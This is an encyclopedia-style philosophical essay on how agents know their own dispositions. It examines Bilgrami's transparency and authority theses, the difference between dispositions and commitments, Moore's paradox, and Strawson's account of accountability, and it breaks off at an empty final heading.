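# How agents know their own dispositions: the transparency and authority theses

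## What it means to know one's own dispositions

Self-knowledge, in the philosopher's sense, is knowledge of one's own mental states, including feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. Some of these states are passing events, such as a twinge of pain or a thought about dinner. Others are dispositions, which are tendencies to think, feel or act in certain ways under certain conditions. A woman can have a short temper on a day when nothing annoys her, and she can believe that Lisbon is in Portugal while asleep.

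How a person knows her own dispositions, when she does know them, is a question for the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of mind. It is also a question for ethics, since people resent one another for acts that result from tempers and prejudices, and the offender sometimes doesn't know she has them. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami brought these concerns together in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), where he defended the transparency thesis and the authority thesis.

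### What a disposition is

The stock example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes the disposition from its manifestation, the shattering, and from the stimulus condition, the blow that triggers the shattering. A glass can sit undamaged in a cupboard for forty years and be fragile the whole time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object can have a disposition without ever behaving in any particular way.

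Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all defined dispositions in the obvious way, with a conditional. On their view, an object has the disposition to do M in conditions C if, and only if, it would do M were C to obtain. A fragile glass in thick packing is a problem for this view. If someone hits the parcel, the glass survives, though most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition by stopping the process that leads from the blow to breakage.

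A stranger case, from C. B. Martin, involves a live electrical wire and a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire dead just before contact. The wire is live, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it, because the conductor's approach would remove the wire's disposition to conduct. David Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not disposed to break when struck but would end up in pieces anyway, because someone within earshot hates the sound and would tear the dish apart.

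Some philosophers still defend the conditional analysis. Choi and Gundersen argue that the glass in its packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. But an exact duplicate of the glass, out of its box, is clearly disposed to break when struck, so on this view two identical glasses would differ in their dispositions only because of their surroundings.

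A person's behavior, like that of a glass, can fail to reveal their dispositions. A man with a violent temper who takes a sedative before every family dinner still has the temper. A timid clerk might become brave the instant a robber appears, every time, and so never act on her timidity. An impatient waiter looks patient as long as the manager is in the room. Even a complete record of what someone did can therefore mislead about what she is disposed to do, and it can mislead her as easily as anyone watching her.

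Everyday words for dispositions also tend to leave out the trigger. "Fragile" does not specify whether twisting or shaking counts, and "irritable" does not specify whether someone is irritable about criticism, about noise or before breakfast. Someone who wonders whether she is irritable may be asking a question with no definite answer until she names the provocation and the reaction. Her question is also one of degree, since one person can be more irritable than another.

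Mental dispositions vary, and philosophers discuss standing beliefs and desires most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses lemonade as an example. Wanting lemonade is partly a tendency to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is some in it, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking it. Believing there is lemonade in the refrigerator is partly a tendency to go there if one wants some, and to feel surprised if there is none. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, similarly describes belief as a readiness to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

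An urge is a more insistent pull towards some act, like a smoker's towards a cigarette after a meal. A habit is a tendency built up by repetition, as when someone moves the kitchen bin and for weeks drops teabags on the floor where it used to stand. Character traits are broader. Irascibility, which an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists beside fragility as a clear case of a disposition, may show in traffic, in meetings and at home. A bias tilts a choice or judgement in a way the person need not notice. In work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), which the encyclopedia describes, people chose among identical products. The products' position apparently swayed them, but they explained their preference by the product's quality.

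"Belief" and "desire" can also refer to commitments that a person ought to live up to.

### First-order states, second-order beliefs and privileged access

A belief or desire about the world, such as the belief that it is raining, is a first-order state. A belief about one's own first-order state, such as the belief that one believes it is raining, is a second-order belief. A person's second-order beliefs can fail to match their first-order states. Suppose Kate trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she does not. She now has the false second-order belief that she does not trust her mother and lacks the true belief that she does.

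Despite such cases, most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people are better placed to know their own minds than to know other things. They call this supposed advantage privileged access, which usually means both that beliefs about one's own mind are especially secure and that one reaches them by a method nobody else can use. Edward Mark (2025) gives an example in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA. If a friend says she thinks there is beer in the fridge, it is reasonable to ask why she thinks so, but it would be almost pedantic to ask how she knows that she thinks so.

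Descartes taught that people can be neither mistaken about their present mental states nor ignorant of them. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) allows that this may be true of sensations, because a pain seems to register with the sufferer as a pain, but he denies that it is true of thoughts and attitudes. People often deceive themselves about these, and both Freudian theory and cognitive science assume that people have many thoughts they never notice. Most philosophers now defend the more modest view that self-knowledge may fall short of certainty and still be more secure than, say, perceptual knowledge of the world.

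### The puzzle and Boghossian's trilemma

It is much easier to see why people should have an advantage in knowing about their own headaches than in knowing their own dispositions. Whether a man would lie to protect his brother is partly a fact about a situation he may never face, and he won't find that fact among his present thoughts, however closely he attends to them. It seems he must learn it as everyone else does, by watching how he behaves.

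Boghossian gave the best-known statement of the general difficulty. He asks how people know what they are thinking, given that the content of a thought depends on its relations to other things. On one influential view, a thought is about water and not gin because of its causal role, the part it plays in reasoning and action. Dispositions raise the same problem directly. Boghossian thinks a person could know such a state only by inner observation, by inference, or on the basis of nothing.

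He appeals to Hume to argue against inner observation. One cannot tell what a thing causes just by inspecting it; one has to see how it behaves over time. Nor can one tell what a coin is worth from inspection alone, since its value depends on social arrangements. Anybody can recognize a dime, but only by inferring its value from the inscription and from what they know about inscriptions. If all coins looked exactly alike and each coin's value depended on the mint it came from, nobody could tell their values by looking. The argument seems strong for dispositions. Even though fragility may well be a matter of a glass's own inner structure, nobody looking at a glass for the first time can see what a hammer would do to it.

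Inference fares better with dispositions than Boghossian's own examples suggest. He has the reader think that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. The reader knows at once that this is what she thought, before the thought could have affected anything she does, so she has no behaviour to infer it from. (His target is Ryle, who held that we learn about ourselves much as we learn about others.)

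Boghossian adds a regress argument against the view that all self-knowledge rests on inference. If a belief that depends on evidence needs evidence the believer can recognise as such, then a person who infers from one of her beliefs that she holds another must already know that she holds the first. On the view that all self-knowledge rests on inference, this knowledge needs a further inference, and so on without end.

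If these arguments work, they show that some self-knowledge does not rest on inference. Knowledge of one's own temper or biases may still rest on it, in which case that knowledge has little privilege. For example, a woman who infers that she has a bad temper from having slammed doors is hardly better placed to know this than her husband, who also heard them slam.

People can know some things without evidence. For example, anyone who thinks "I am here now" is right. Tyler Burge found something similar in self-knowledge. If someone judges that she is thinking that writing requires concentration, she thereby thinks that writing requires concentration, so her judgement makes itself true. Boghossian replies that this does not hold for standing states such as beliefs and desires, since a person can judge that she has one when she does not. He also points out that people can direct attention to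 their own thoughts, that adults report on their inner states better than children, and that everybody sometimes gets it wrong. All this would be very odd if self-knowledge needed no evidence.

Boghossian calls the result a paradox, because premises that look acceptable lead to a conclusion he cannot seriously entertain, that nobody knows her own mind. The replies differ over which premise to give up.

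Burge and John Heil deny that recognising a state requires identifying the relations that make it the state it is. A person can see that a coin is round, for example, without knowing how the molecules lie at its edge. Boghossian accepts the coin example but replies that his argument needs only the weaker principle that mere inspection does not reveal relations. David Pitt argues that people can know their attitudes by introspection, which he treats as inner observation, and he counts this against the view that relations make those attitudes what they are.

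Others accept that we know our attitudes by inference. Quassim Cassam, whose reasoning appears in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the trilemma to argue that this knowledge must come from inference because it cannot come from inner observation or from nothing. Krista Lawlor's example shows how a person who relies on inference can still have advantages over an onlooker. Katherine, standing by her son's crib, finds the words "have another" going through her mind. She imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that the image makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. An onlooker has no access to the words or to the feeling. Imagination also lets her test a disposition without waiting for its trigger, though she might react differently to a real baby.

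Other philosophers see a closer tie between a state and knowledge of it. Christopher Peacocke holds that consciously judging that it is snowing gives a person a reason to ascribe to herself, without inference, the belief that it is snowing, which includes a tendency to put on boots. Sydney Shoemaker holds that for a rational creature with the concept of belief, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it, so the creature doesn't need observation or inference to know of the belief. Agentialists explain self-knowledge by the fact that people exercise agency over their attitudes and are responsible for them.

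Bilgrami is an agentialist, and he comes closest to accepting that self-knowledge rests on nothing, because he denies that beliefs about one's own commitments need any evidential support. Such proposals suit beliefs and intentions much better than biases. For example, nobody decides, for reasons, to prefer a product because of its position. Partly for this reason, some philosophers are pluralists, who expect people to know different mental states by different methods.

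### Two meanings of "transparency"

The word "transparency" has two uses in this literature. In the first, it names a method of finding out what one believes by considering the subject of the belief. A person who wants to know whether she believes it will rain, for example, looks at the sky. The usual source is a remark by Gareth Evans about how someone would answer a question about her expectations of war. In the second, transparency is a property of mental states. *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (Bilgrami 2010) calls a belief or desire transparent if, by its very nature, the person who has it knows that she has it. Bilgrami stresses that she doesn't need to do anything like looking or checking.

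The transparency and authority theses are easy to confuse. Mark, for example, describes transparency accounts as explaining how one learns about one's mind by attending to the world, and then lists Bilgrami among those who have offered one.

The difference between the transparency method and Bilgrami's transparency thesis matters most for dispositions. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, argues that the method does not yield knowledge of dispositional beliefs, and Mark agrees. Bilgrami nevertheless counts some dispositions as transparent in his sense. These views are compatible because a person might know a disposition simply by having it, even if she could not discover it by looking at the world. Using "transparency method" for the procedure and "transparency thesis" for Bilgrami's claim about states avoids confusing the two.

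### The two theses in their bare form

Bilgrami starts from two conditionals, which he calls "stark" and soon qualifies.

(T), the transparency thesis: whoever believes or desires something believes that she believes or desires it.

(A), the authority thesis: whoever believes that she believes or desires something does believe or desire it.

(T) rules out ignorance of one's first-order states, while (A) rules out error in one's second-order beliefs. They are converses, so either could hold without the other. Many writers also use "first-person authority" to mean the custom of taking people's word about their own minds. (A) is a stronger claim, since that custom could survive even if people were quite often wrong.

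Neither thesis is plausible without qualification. Kate trusts her mother without believing that she does, contrary to (T), and believes that she distrusts her mother when she doesn't, contrary to (A). Taken literally, (T) also has an odd consequence. Since second-order beliefs are beliefs too, anyone who believed that it was raining would also have to believe that she believed it, believe that she believed that she believed it, and so on without end. Bilgrami restricts (T) to states within a person's accountable agency, which include some dispositions, and (A) to commitments.

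## Two senses of belief and desire, as dispositions and as commitments

The authority thesis covers commitments but not dispositions, so it matters little unless the two differ. Bilgrami argues that they do, and that people overlook the difference because "belief" and "desire" each have two meanings. His example is the desire to smoke a cigarette. A man's desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition. If he thinks he ought to smoke, his desire is a commitment. The second kind is rarer with cigarettes, but an actor playing a detective might think he ought to smoke without feeling any urge to.

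Someone can have both the urge and the commitment. Bilgrami holds that such a person has two states, which is why he calls the word "desire" ambiguous. He also says the two look different from inside. The thought "This is desired by me" is an observation about oneself and need not move anyone to act, while the thought "This is desirable" has some pull on the person who thinks it.

Belief also has these two senses. Suppose a woman believes that there is a table in front of her. As a disposition, her belief is a tendency that, together with her desires, makes her walk round it. As a commitment, it commits her to other beliefs, such as that there is something in front of her and that she will hurt herself if she runs into it. She ought to believe these things even if they have never crossed her mind.

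This might seem to give people far too many commitments. In *Fool's Good and other Issues* (2010), his comments on Bilgrami's book, Calvin Normore says that he seems to have commitments to his family that he never undertook, and others that follow logically from what he thinks without his realising it. Bilgrami replies that, in his narrower use of the word, what a belief commits someone to becomes one of her commitments only when she acknowledges it. A mathematician who accepts some axioms is committed to every theorem that follows from them, but the theorems nobody has proved are not among her commitments. Bilgrami excludes them because nobody could justly resent her for failing to live up to all of them.

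### How to tell a commitment from a disposition

Bilgrami distinguishes dispositions from commitments by whether failing to act is evidence against having them. If a man has cigarettes, time and privacy but never smokes, there is reason to doubt that he has the urge to smoke. But a woman committed to answering letters promptly can let them pile up for a month and still have the commitment, because commitments are norms, and people can fail to meet their norms.

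She does have to be ready to accept criticism for her failure if she becomes aware of it, and to try to do better, perhaps by cultivating the dispositions that would get the letters answered. Bilgrami counts this readiness as sufficient for having the commitment, so she can have it during the month when she hasn't noticed the pile.

The test needs some care, because a masked disposition also survives without showing itself. Bilgrami allows for this by considering only what happens in suitable conditions, but even then some dispositions show themselves only by chance. Normore describes a bomb wired to a Geiger counter next to some radioactive material. The bomb goes off if the counter clicks often enough, and an identical bomb in an identical set-up may never go off. He uses the example to argue that similar causes need not have similar effects. It also shows that surviving failure can't be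 what sets commitments apart, since a bomb that hasn't gone off is still just as liable to explode.

Bilgrami gives a better answer in his remarks on causes. When a commitment does not lead to the action it should have led to, the person who holds it is expected to do better, whereas no such demand applies to a bomb that fails to explode. This demand distinguishes commitments from dispositions, and it explains why commitments survive failure.

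### The pincer argument

A naturalist in this debate thinks that the terms of the natural sciences are enough to describe what beliefs and desires are, and so will say that a commitment is just a complicated disposition. Donald Davidson took a middle position, on which beliefs and desires are dispositions governed by principles of rationality. Bilgrami thinks this concedes too much to naturalism. He holds that beliefs and desires are themselves norms, or "internal oughts", and defends this with what he calls a pincer argument, whose two parts come from G. E. Moore and Gottlob Frege.

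Moore argued against defining "good" in natural terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it is a real question, so the definition must be wrong. Bilgrami applies the same reasoning to the mind. A person who knows that she has every disposition to do something can still ask whether she ought to do it, as smokers often do. If that is a real question, then "desire", in the sense of a commitment, does not mean the same as any description of her dispositions.

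Moore's argument works only against definitions, and most naturalists nowadays do not offer any. They claim instead that beliefs will turn out to be dispositions, just as water turned out to be H2O, and Hesperus, the evening star, turned out to be Phosphorus, the morning star. Nobody could have learned these things from a dictionary. Bilgrami therefore adds the Fregean arm, which goes as follows:

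1. Even if a certain belief is a certain set of dispositions, someone can deny this without contradicting herself. She merely lacks some information.
2. If the words contributed only what they refer to, she would be denying that a thing is itself. To explain why she is consistent, the word for the belief must also have a sense, roughly a way of presenting the thing it refers to.
3. This sense expresses either a natural property or a non-natural one.
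4. If it expresses a non-natural property, naturalism is false.
5. If it expresses a natural property, the naturalist has given the meaning of the word in natural terms. That is a definition, and Moore's question applies to it.

Normore doubts both arms. Bilgrami links the Moorean arm to Saul Kripke, who argued that a person's dispositions do not settle which rule she is following. For example, a boy who always forgets to carry is disposed to get his sums wrong, but he is still trying to add. Normore replies that Kripke's argument differs from Moore's and shows at most that a rule is not simply a disposition. Following the rule might still essentially involve acting on a disposition. Bilgrami accepts this, since on his view people live up to their commitments when their dispositions match them. He needs to claim only that the commitment is not itself the disposition.

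A more serious problem is that one can ask Moore's question about commitments too. If being committed to something is thinking that one ought to do it, then "I think I ought to report my brother to the police, but ought I to?" also seems to be a real question, since people make mistakes about what they ought to do. The same reasoning would then show that commitments are not commitments. Perhaps someone who seriously asks this has already begun to suspend her commitment, while a smoker who asks whether he ought to smoke has not begun to lose his urge. That does seem to be a difference, but then the argument depends on it, and Moore's question proves little by itself.

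Normore objects to the Fregean arm, saying that we can find "Cicero is not Octavian" coherent without supposing that "Cicero" has a sense. ("Cicero is not Tully" would be a better example, since Tully is another name for Cicero, whereas Octavian was a different man.) Bilgrami answers that names need senses too. Philosophers who do without them have explained the speaker's consistency by the different causal chains that connect each name to the man, or by syntactic differences in an inner language of thought. The speaker has no access to either, so on these accounts she would not know her own thoughts, and Bilgrami thinks a theory of reference is a poor reason to deny her that knowledge. Anyone who sides against Frege in this long-standing dispute about names can stop the pincer at step 2.

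Bilgrami also argues that if "good" had a reference but no sense, everyone might always have been wrong about what is good, pursuing "fool's good" much as prospectors dig up fool's gold. He finds this absurd. Normore finds it fairly easy to imagine, since one tradition holds that it is good to kill one's innocent son if God commands it, and another treats this as a model of evil. Bilgrami replies that such disagreement shows that many judgements about the good are wrong, but not that all of them could be. He thinks anything that motivated people and applied universally in the way goodness does would serve just as well.

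Thomas Baldwin, in his *Comments* on the book (2010), objects to step 4. Saying that a word does not express a natural property may mean that the word does not present the property in natural terms, or that the property is not natural. Only the second would refute the naturalist. Someone who thinks of water as the stuff in rivers is thinking of H2O, though not in chemical terms.

Bilgrami answers with a criterion he takes from Quine, that the terms we need to describe the world determine what properties there are. He argues that since we need normative terms, there are normative properties. He adds that without some such criterion we would probably end up with an error theory, on which all our normative judgements are mistaken.

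Baldwin seems to have the stronger argument here. Quine's criterion may show that normative properties exist, but the question was whether they are distinct from all natural ones. A lost traveller can't do without the word "here", even though it refers to a place on the map. So the pincer argument does not rule out that every commitment is in fact some complicated natural state. It better supports the more modest claim that to think of a state as a commitment is not to think of it as a tendency.

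### Are commitments second-order dispositions?

Bilgrami concludes only that beliefs and desires are not first-order dispositions, and he says in a footnote that he chose the words "first order" deliberately. The readiness to try to do better may well be a second-order disposition, one that concerns a person's other dispositions. For example, a man who is committed to being patient might have a short temper but also a tendency to feel ashamed of it and count to ten. Bilgrami allows for such dispositions but denies that they reduce commitments to anything else.

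Bilgrami says that readiness is sufficient for commitment. If readiness is a disposition, then a disposition is sufficient for commitment, and the concession gives the naturalist nearly what they wanted. Readiness also behaves like a disposition under Bilgrami's own test. The man can lose his temper any number of times and still be committed to patience. But if he shrugs every time friends point out his outbursts, they will start to doubt that he is committed at all, just as they would doubt the urge of a smoker who never smoked.

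Bilgrami can still say that the readiness has to be of the right kind. A lapsed Catholic may feel bad whenever she misses Mass and tend to make herself go the following week. She has a second-order disposition, but she may still seriously ask whether she ought to go and decide that there is no reason to. She does not accept her own criticism, because accepting criticism means taking it to be deserved. If we have to describe the readiness in terms of what is deserved, we have not reduced the "ought" to anything else.

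With the concession in the footnote, commitments are partly dispositional, but there is still a distinction between tending to do something and being ready to hold oneself to doing it. However, people might be wrong about how ready they are, which would be a problem for the authority thesis.

### Moore's paradox

Baldwin rejects the pincer, but he agrees that beliefs are commitments. His reason is Moore's paradox. It would be absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", although both halves could easily be true. The absurdity disappears in the past tense ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it") and in the third person ("It's raining, but she doesn't believe it"). "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is as absurd as the original. McGlynn (2019), in *Suspicious Minds*, notes that philosophers widely accept that the paradox arises for thoughts as well as assertions,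 so the problem isn't only that the speaker would mislead other people.

According to Baldwin, someone who thinks "I believe it is raining, but it isn't" commits herself to its raining by attributing the belief to herself, and then takes that commitment back. He thinks the same is true of intentions, since "I intend to go to New York, but I'm not going to" is just as incoherent. If a belief were only a tendency, it is hard to see why the thought about rain would be incoherent, since a driver can say "I tend to drive as if the road were icy, but it isn't" without absurdity.

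In *Belief, Assertion and Moore's Paradox*, Chan finds a related conflict between two widely held views. The first is that belief must show itself in dispositions to act. The second, which most people use to explain Moore's paradox, is that anyone who asserts something presents himself as believing it. Chan argues that these views have contradictory implications about Moorean assertions, so at least one is false. This alone doesn't refute the dispositional view, since its defenders could look for another explanation of the paradox.

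Desires are different, since someone giving up smoking can naturally say "I want another cigarette, but I'm not going to have one." Baldwin infers that only the desires a person endorses are commitments, because she does not take a craving she rejects as a reason to do anything. Bilgrami replies that he had already distinguished desires that are mere dispositions from those that are commitments, and had discussed how people come to endorse their dispositions. He avoids Moore's paradox because it depends on people putting their second-order beliefs into words, and he wants to show that there are commitments without relying on that.

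The two agree on the main point, though even endorsed desires don't produce a paradox of Baldwin's form. "I'm committed to giving up smoking, but I'm not going to manage it today" is coherent, as one would expect if commitments can survive failure. A closer parallel to the belief case would be "I'm committed to giving up smoking, but there is nothing to be said for giving it up", which does sound absurd. It seems that a belief commits the believer to something's being true, and an endorsed desire commits her to something's being worth doing.

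### One kind of belief or two

Annalisa Coliva thinks that some sentences of the form "I believe that P, but not P" are perfectly all right. In her example, which McGlynn quotes, Jane tells her friends that her husband Jim is completely trustworthy. Yet she searches his pockets before doing the laundry, opens the drawers in his studio and lingers over the messages on his laptop. After a friend explains Freud's theories to her, Jane concludes that she does believe Jim is unfaithful, although he isn't. Coliva thinks that Jane is reporting a belief that is only a disposition, which she discovered from her own behaviour.

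In *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, Coliva divides beliefs, desires and intentions into "commissive" attitudes and purely dispositional ones. Commissive attitudes rest on an actual or at least possible assessment of reasons, and people are rationally responsible for having them. In *Précis*, Coliva (2019) follows Bilgrami in adding that whoever has such an attitude must be able to accept criticism, or to criticise herself, for not living up to it. Purely dispositional beliefs do not result from deliberation and are not under direct control. In *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, Coliva counts the unconscious attitudes Freud described as purely dispositional.

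On this view, Moore's paradox arises only when the belief is a commitment. Coliva first explains the paradox by saying that the believer would knowingly be reasoning from contradictory premises, which is irrational. But a person might be that irrational, and then she would be describing herself correctly. So Coliva makes the stronger claim that nobody can knowingly and willingly be committed to both P and not-P, because the two commitments would require incompatible actions, such as opening her umbrella and leaving it closed. McGlynn is puzzled by this, because believing that it's raining calls for an umbrella only if one wants to stay dry and has no better way to do so. It is much clearer that the belief commits one to using "it's raining" as a premise.

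Coliva also distinguishes the two kinds of attitude more sharply than Bilgrami does. She holds that people can know their own dispositional beliefs only in roughly the way they know other people's, though with their own feelings and conscious thoughts as extra evidence. This conflicts with Bilgrami's view that some dispositions are transparent. She also says that people are not rationally responsible for their dispositional beliefs, while he thinks we may resent people for acting on dispositions they know they have. These claims may be compatible, since one can resent a spiteful remark without thinking the spite came from weighing reasons.

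Other philosophers see no need for commitments as a separate kind of belief. In *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998), Philip Pettit takes believing something to be a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), on which to believe something is to fit, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. These include dispositions to act and speak in certain ways, to draw certain conclusions, and to feel surprise if the belief turns out to be false. None of them is essential, and someone who has only some of them may be in between believing and not believing.

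Jane would be such a case, because she talks and reasons as if she trusts her husband but searches his pockets. Schwitzgebel would describe what she tends to do, say and feel rather than attribute two beliefs to her, and he would see no further question about what she really believes.

Schwitzgebel's view can also accommodate much of what Bilgrami says about commitment. People who believe that it's raining tend to feel foolish when someone catches them without an umbrella, and a readiness to accept criticism could be part of the cluster too. Since Bilgrami allows that this readiness may involve second-order dispositions, he can't object to including it. They still disagree about how much it counts. Schwitzgebel treats it as one disposition among many, which the others can outweigh, while Bilgrami thinks it is enough by itself. On Bilgrami's view, if Jane is ready to criticise herself for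 snooping, she believes that Jim is faithful, however much she snoops.

The two may be interested in different things. We need to know Jane's dispositions to predict what she will do on laundry day, and her commitments to know what she stands by. McGlynn asks why, in that case, we should call both beliefs. The word might be like "jade", which refers to two different minerals, or we might keep it for one state and use another word for the other. Tamar Gendler has suggested "alief" for something like the dispositional kind. Coliva replies that they are two kinds of the same thing, because someone with a committed belief has at least some of the behavioural dispositions that go with the dispositional one. But if this is what makes a commitment a belief, then a commitment that made no difference to how a person tends to behave would not be a belief, which favours Schwitzgebel's view.

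## The transparency thesis and the argument from accountability

The transparency thesis in its bare form, (T), is that whoever believes or desires something believes that she does. It fails in cases like Kate's. Jackman reports in *Transparency, Responsibility, and Self-Knowledge* that Bilgrami at one point states the thesis only as a presumption, which allows for exceptions. But Bar-On (2007) writes in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a review of Bilgrami's book of the same title, that Bilgrami hopes to show that transparency holds as a matter of conceptual necessity.

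To get there he adds a condition. The version he usually works with is this:

Given agency, whoever believes or desires something believes that she believes or desires it.

"Agency" here means accountable action. People are accountable when they are justified targets of what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. Written out in full, the thesis is that a person knows one of her beliefs or desires to the extent that it meets at least one of two conditions:

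- It rationalises, or potentially rationalises, an action or conclusion that is or can be the object of justified reactive attitudes.
- It is or can be the object of justified reactive attitudes itself.

A desire rationalises an action when it gives the agent's reason for acting, as a wish for revenge might rationalise a rude email. The other condition is included because people also resent states of mind. A man may resent his friend's contempt for him even if the friend always behaves well.

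The full version is about knowledge and the shorter one only about belief, but this makes little difference for Bilgrami. If someone has a desire and believes that she has it, her belief is true. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, another review with the same title as the book, Tekin points out that true belief is the only part of the ordinary notion of knowledge that Bilgrami keeps.

The condition also stops the regress that threatened the bare thesis, in which every belief requires a further belief about it. A woman's belief that she wants a drink is not usually her reason for anything, so she needn't have a further belief about it.

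The thesis covers fewer dispositions than one might expect. A short temper may explain why a man shouted at the plumber, but his reason for shouting was that the plumber had flooded the kitchen. Similarly, a product's position may sway shoppers without being their reason for choosing it. The thesis therefore covers tempers and biases only if people can justifiably resent the temper or bias itself. Urges and standing desires fit much better. Bar-On thinks that the argument applies at most to beliefs and desires that serve as reasons for action. She says it leaves out, among other things, sensations, emotions, passing thoughts, and simple wants that people may share with animals and young children, such as wanting a piece of fruit.

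### What "potentially" covers

A woman may hold a grudge against her sister for years, and know that she does, without ever acting on it. If she did act on it, her sister could justifiably resent what she did. In Bilgrami's terms, the grudge potentially rationalises an action, because it would, as it is now, be the woman's reason for acting.

A repressed grudge is different. Suppose the woman is unaware of it until two years of psychoanalysis reveal it. From then on she may act on it knowingly, and others may blame her. In a sense, then, the grudge could always have rationalised a blameworthy act. Bilgrami excludes this sense because the grudge first had to become known to her. Without the exclusion, the thesis would imply that she knew of the grudge before the analysis began. He admits that the distinction is easy to miss and that "potential" may be the wrong word.

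Bilgrami thinks no one would be justified in resenting what the grudge makes her do while it is repressed. His reason is a further claim about blame, which doesn't follow from the meaning of "potentially". So the thesis is not just that known states are known, although excluding the grudge can look circular because the status in question is whether she knows of it.

### The separate argument for commitments

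Bilgrami gives a short argument for the transparency of commitments without appealing to resentment. To have a commitment, a person must be ready to try to do better when she fails to live up to it. She can't try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know she has. So, he concludes, anyone who has a commitment knows that she has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his claim is stronger than the claim that rational agents are able to know their attitudes. He thinks that they could not exercise the agency involved in believing unless they actually knew their beliefs.

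The argument seems to rest on a confusion between trying and being ready to try. Suppose Ruth has always returned favours without thinking about it. One week she forgets to thank a neighbour who fed her cat, and when her son mentions it she is ashamed and goes straight round with flowers. She was ready to do better all along, but she may have learned only then that she holds herself to this standard. She knows of her commitment by the time she tries, but it doesn't follow that she knew of it a week earlier. Bilgrami himself requires only that she would try to do better if she noticed her failure.

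Bilgrami could reply that Ruth had only a habit until she recognised the standard as her own. This would fit his answer to Normore about commitments that nobody undertook. He said that a person has only the commitments she acknowledges. But Normore also mentions commitments that he did undertake and doesn't acknowledge. An example might be a man who promised his dying aunt to look after her dog and has since put it out of his mind. Normore is more inclined to think that reasons are transparent. On his view, if he is committed to one claim, and to a second claim following from it, he is committed to the second whether or not he realises it, but it becomes one of his reasons only when he does. Bilgrami replies that what Normore calls reasons may be just what he himself calls commitments.

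If acknowledgement is part of what "commitment" means, it is hardly surprising that people know their commitments. Bilgrami restricts the word because of what others could justly resent, so the argument for commitments depends more on accountability than it seemed to. His reason also doesn't cover all of Normore's cases. It would be absurd to resent a mathematician over a theorem that nobody has proved, but the aunt's other relatives might well resent the man who forgot the dog.

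### Strawson's account of freedom

Bilgrami needs another argument for dispositions, because a person can have an urge without being ready to do anything about it. He starts from Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", which is about free will.

Hard determinists and libertarians both assume that freedom is incompatible with universal causation. Hard determinists conclude that nobody acts freely, since everything has a cause, while libertarians conclude that the will can escape causation, since people do act freely. Compatibilists such as David Hume reject the shared assumption and hold that an act is unfree only if it has a coercive cause, such as chains. On their view, an act that comes from someone's own character and passions can be free even though it has causes. Later writers also counted threats as coercive, and Robert Nozick included a bribe offered to someone who desperately needs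 the money.

As Bilgrami reads him, Strawson saw that this leaves out what makes a cause coercive. Suppose a clerk takes a bribe to pay for his daughter's operation. Studying the bribe more closely won't be enough to tell us whether it coerced him. We also have to consider whether to resent or excuse what he did. But we can't understand blame without causes either, since we blame people for acts with a certain sort of cause. So Strawson is not simply reversing Hume's order of explanation by starting with blame and working out the causes from it.

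Baldwin doubts that any of this was new, since Hume had already said that actions deserve praise or blame only when they come from a person's character and passions. Bilgrami replies that Hume makes blame depend on the action having the right sort of cause, which most of Strawson's opponents would accept. But they would not accept that we need to consider blame to identify that cause.

### From accountability to self-knowledge

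According to Strawson, to resent an action is to presuppose that it was free. Bilgrami adds that justified resentment also presupposes that the agent knew what she was doing and why. Jackman and Bar-On both set out his reasoning in steps. Applied to dispositions, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Free actions are those for which the agent is accountable, so that others could be justified in resenting them.
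2. Others can be justified in resenting an action only if the agent knows what she is doing.
3. She knows what she is doing only if she knows the beliefs and desires that rationalise the action.
4. Dispositions, such as urges, rationalise some of the actions for which people are accountable.
5. So people know the dispositions that rationalise their accountable actions.

Suppose Dan eats the cake that his flatmate was saving for her birthday. He has a strong urge to eat it, but he has no commitment to eating it and thinks he shouldn't. If his flatmate is right to resent this, Dan must have known that he was eating her cake, and he could hardly have known that without knowing that he wanted it.

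Step 3 is less obvious in other cases. A man refuses to lend his brother the car and sincerely says that he is worried about the insurance, when he is really jealous. He knows that he is refusing and that his brother will have to walk home in the rain, so in one sense he knows what he is doing. But he doesn't know that he is getting back at his brother. Bilgrami doesn't have to rely on step 3, because he also says that resentment is unjustified when the agent doesn't know the states that rationalise the action. This is stronger than the claim that the agent must know what she is doing, and it needs more support.

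Bar-On notes that such an argument proves only that if people act freely, they know the states that rationalise their free actions. To show that anyone has such knowledge, the argument must also assume that some actions are free. This worries some philosophers, because it is very hard to deny that people know their own minds and rather easier to doubt that they are free. In Jackman's version, the extra premise is that reactive attitudes are a non-negotiable part of our lives. He mentions that some critics consider such arguments little more than sophisticated wishful thinking.

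Bar-On also suggests a more modest reading, on which Bilgrami merely models his defence of self-knowledge on Strawson's defence of freedom. An addict who can't help what he does doesn't show that nobody is free. Likewise, a Freudian patient who doesn't know what he wants doesn't show that nobody has self-knowledge, because we can understand his case only as a departure from a standard that people normally meet. She finds much in the book that fits this reading but thinks he wants the stronger claim that free agency requires self-knowledge.

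### Why reactive attitudes need a justification

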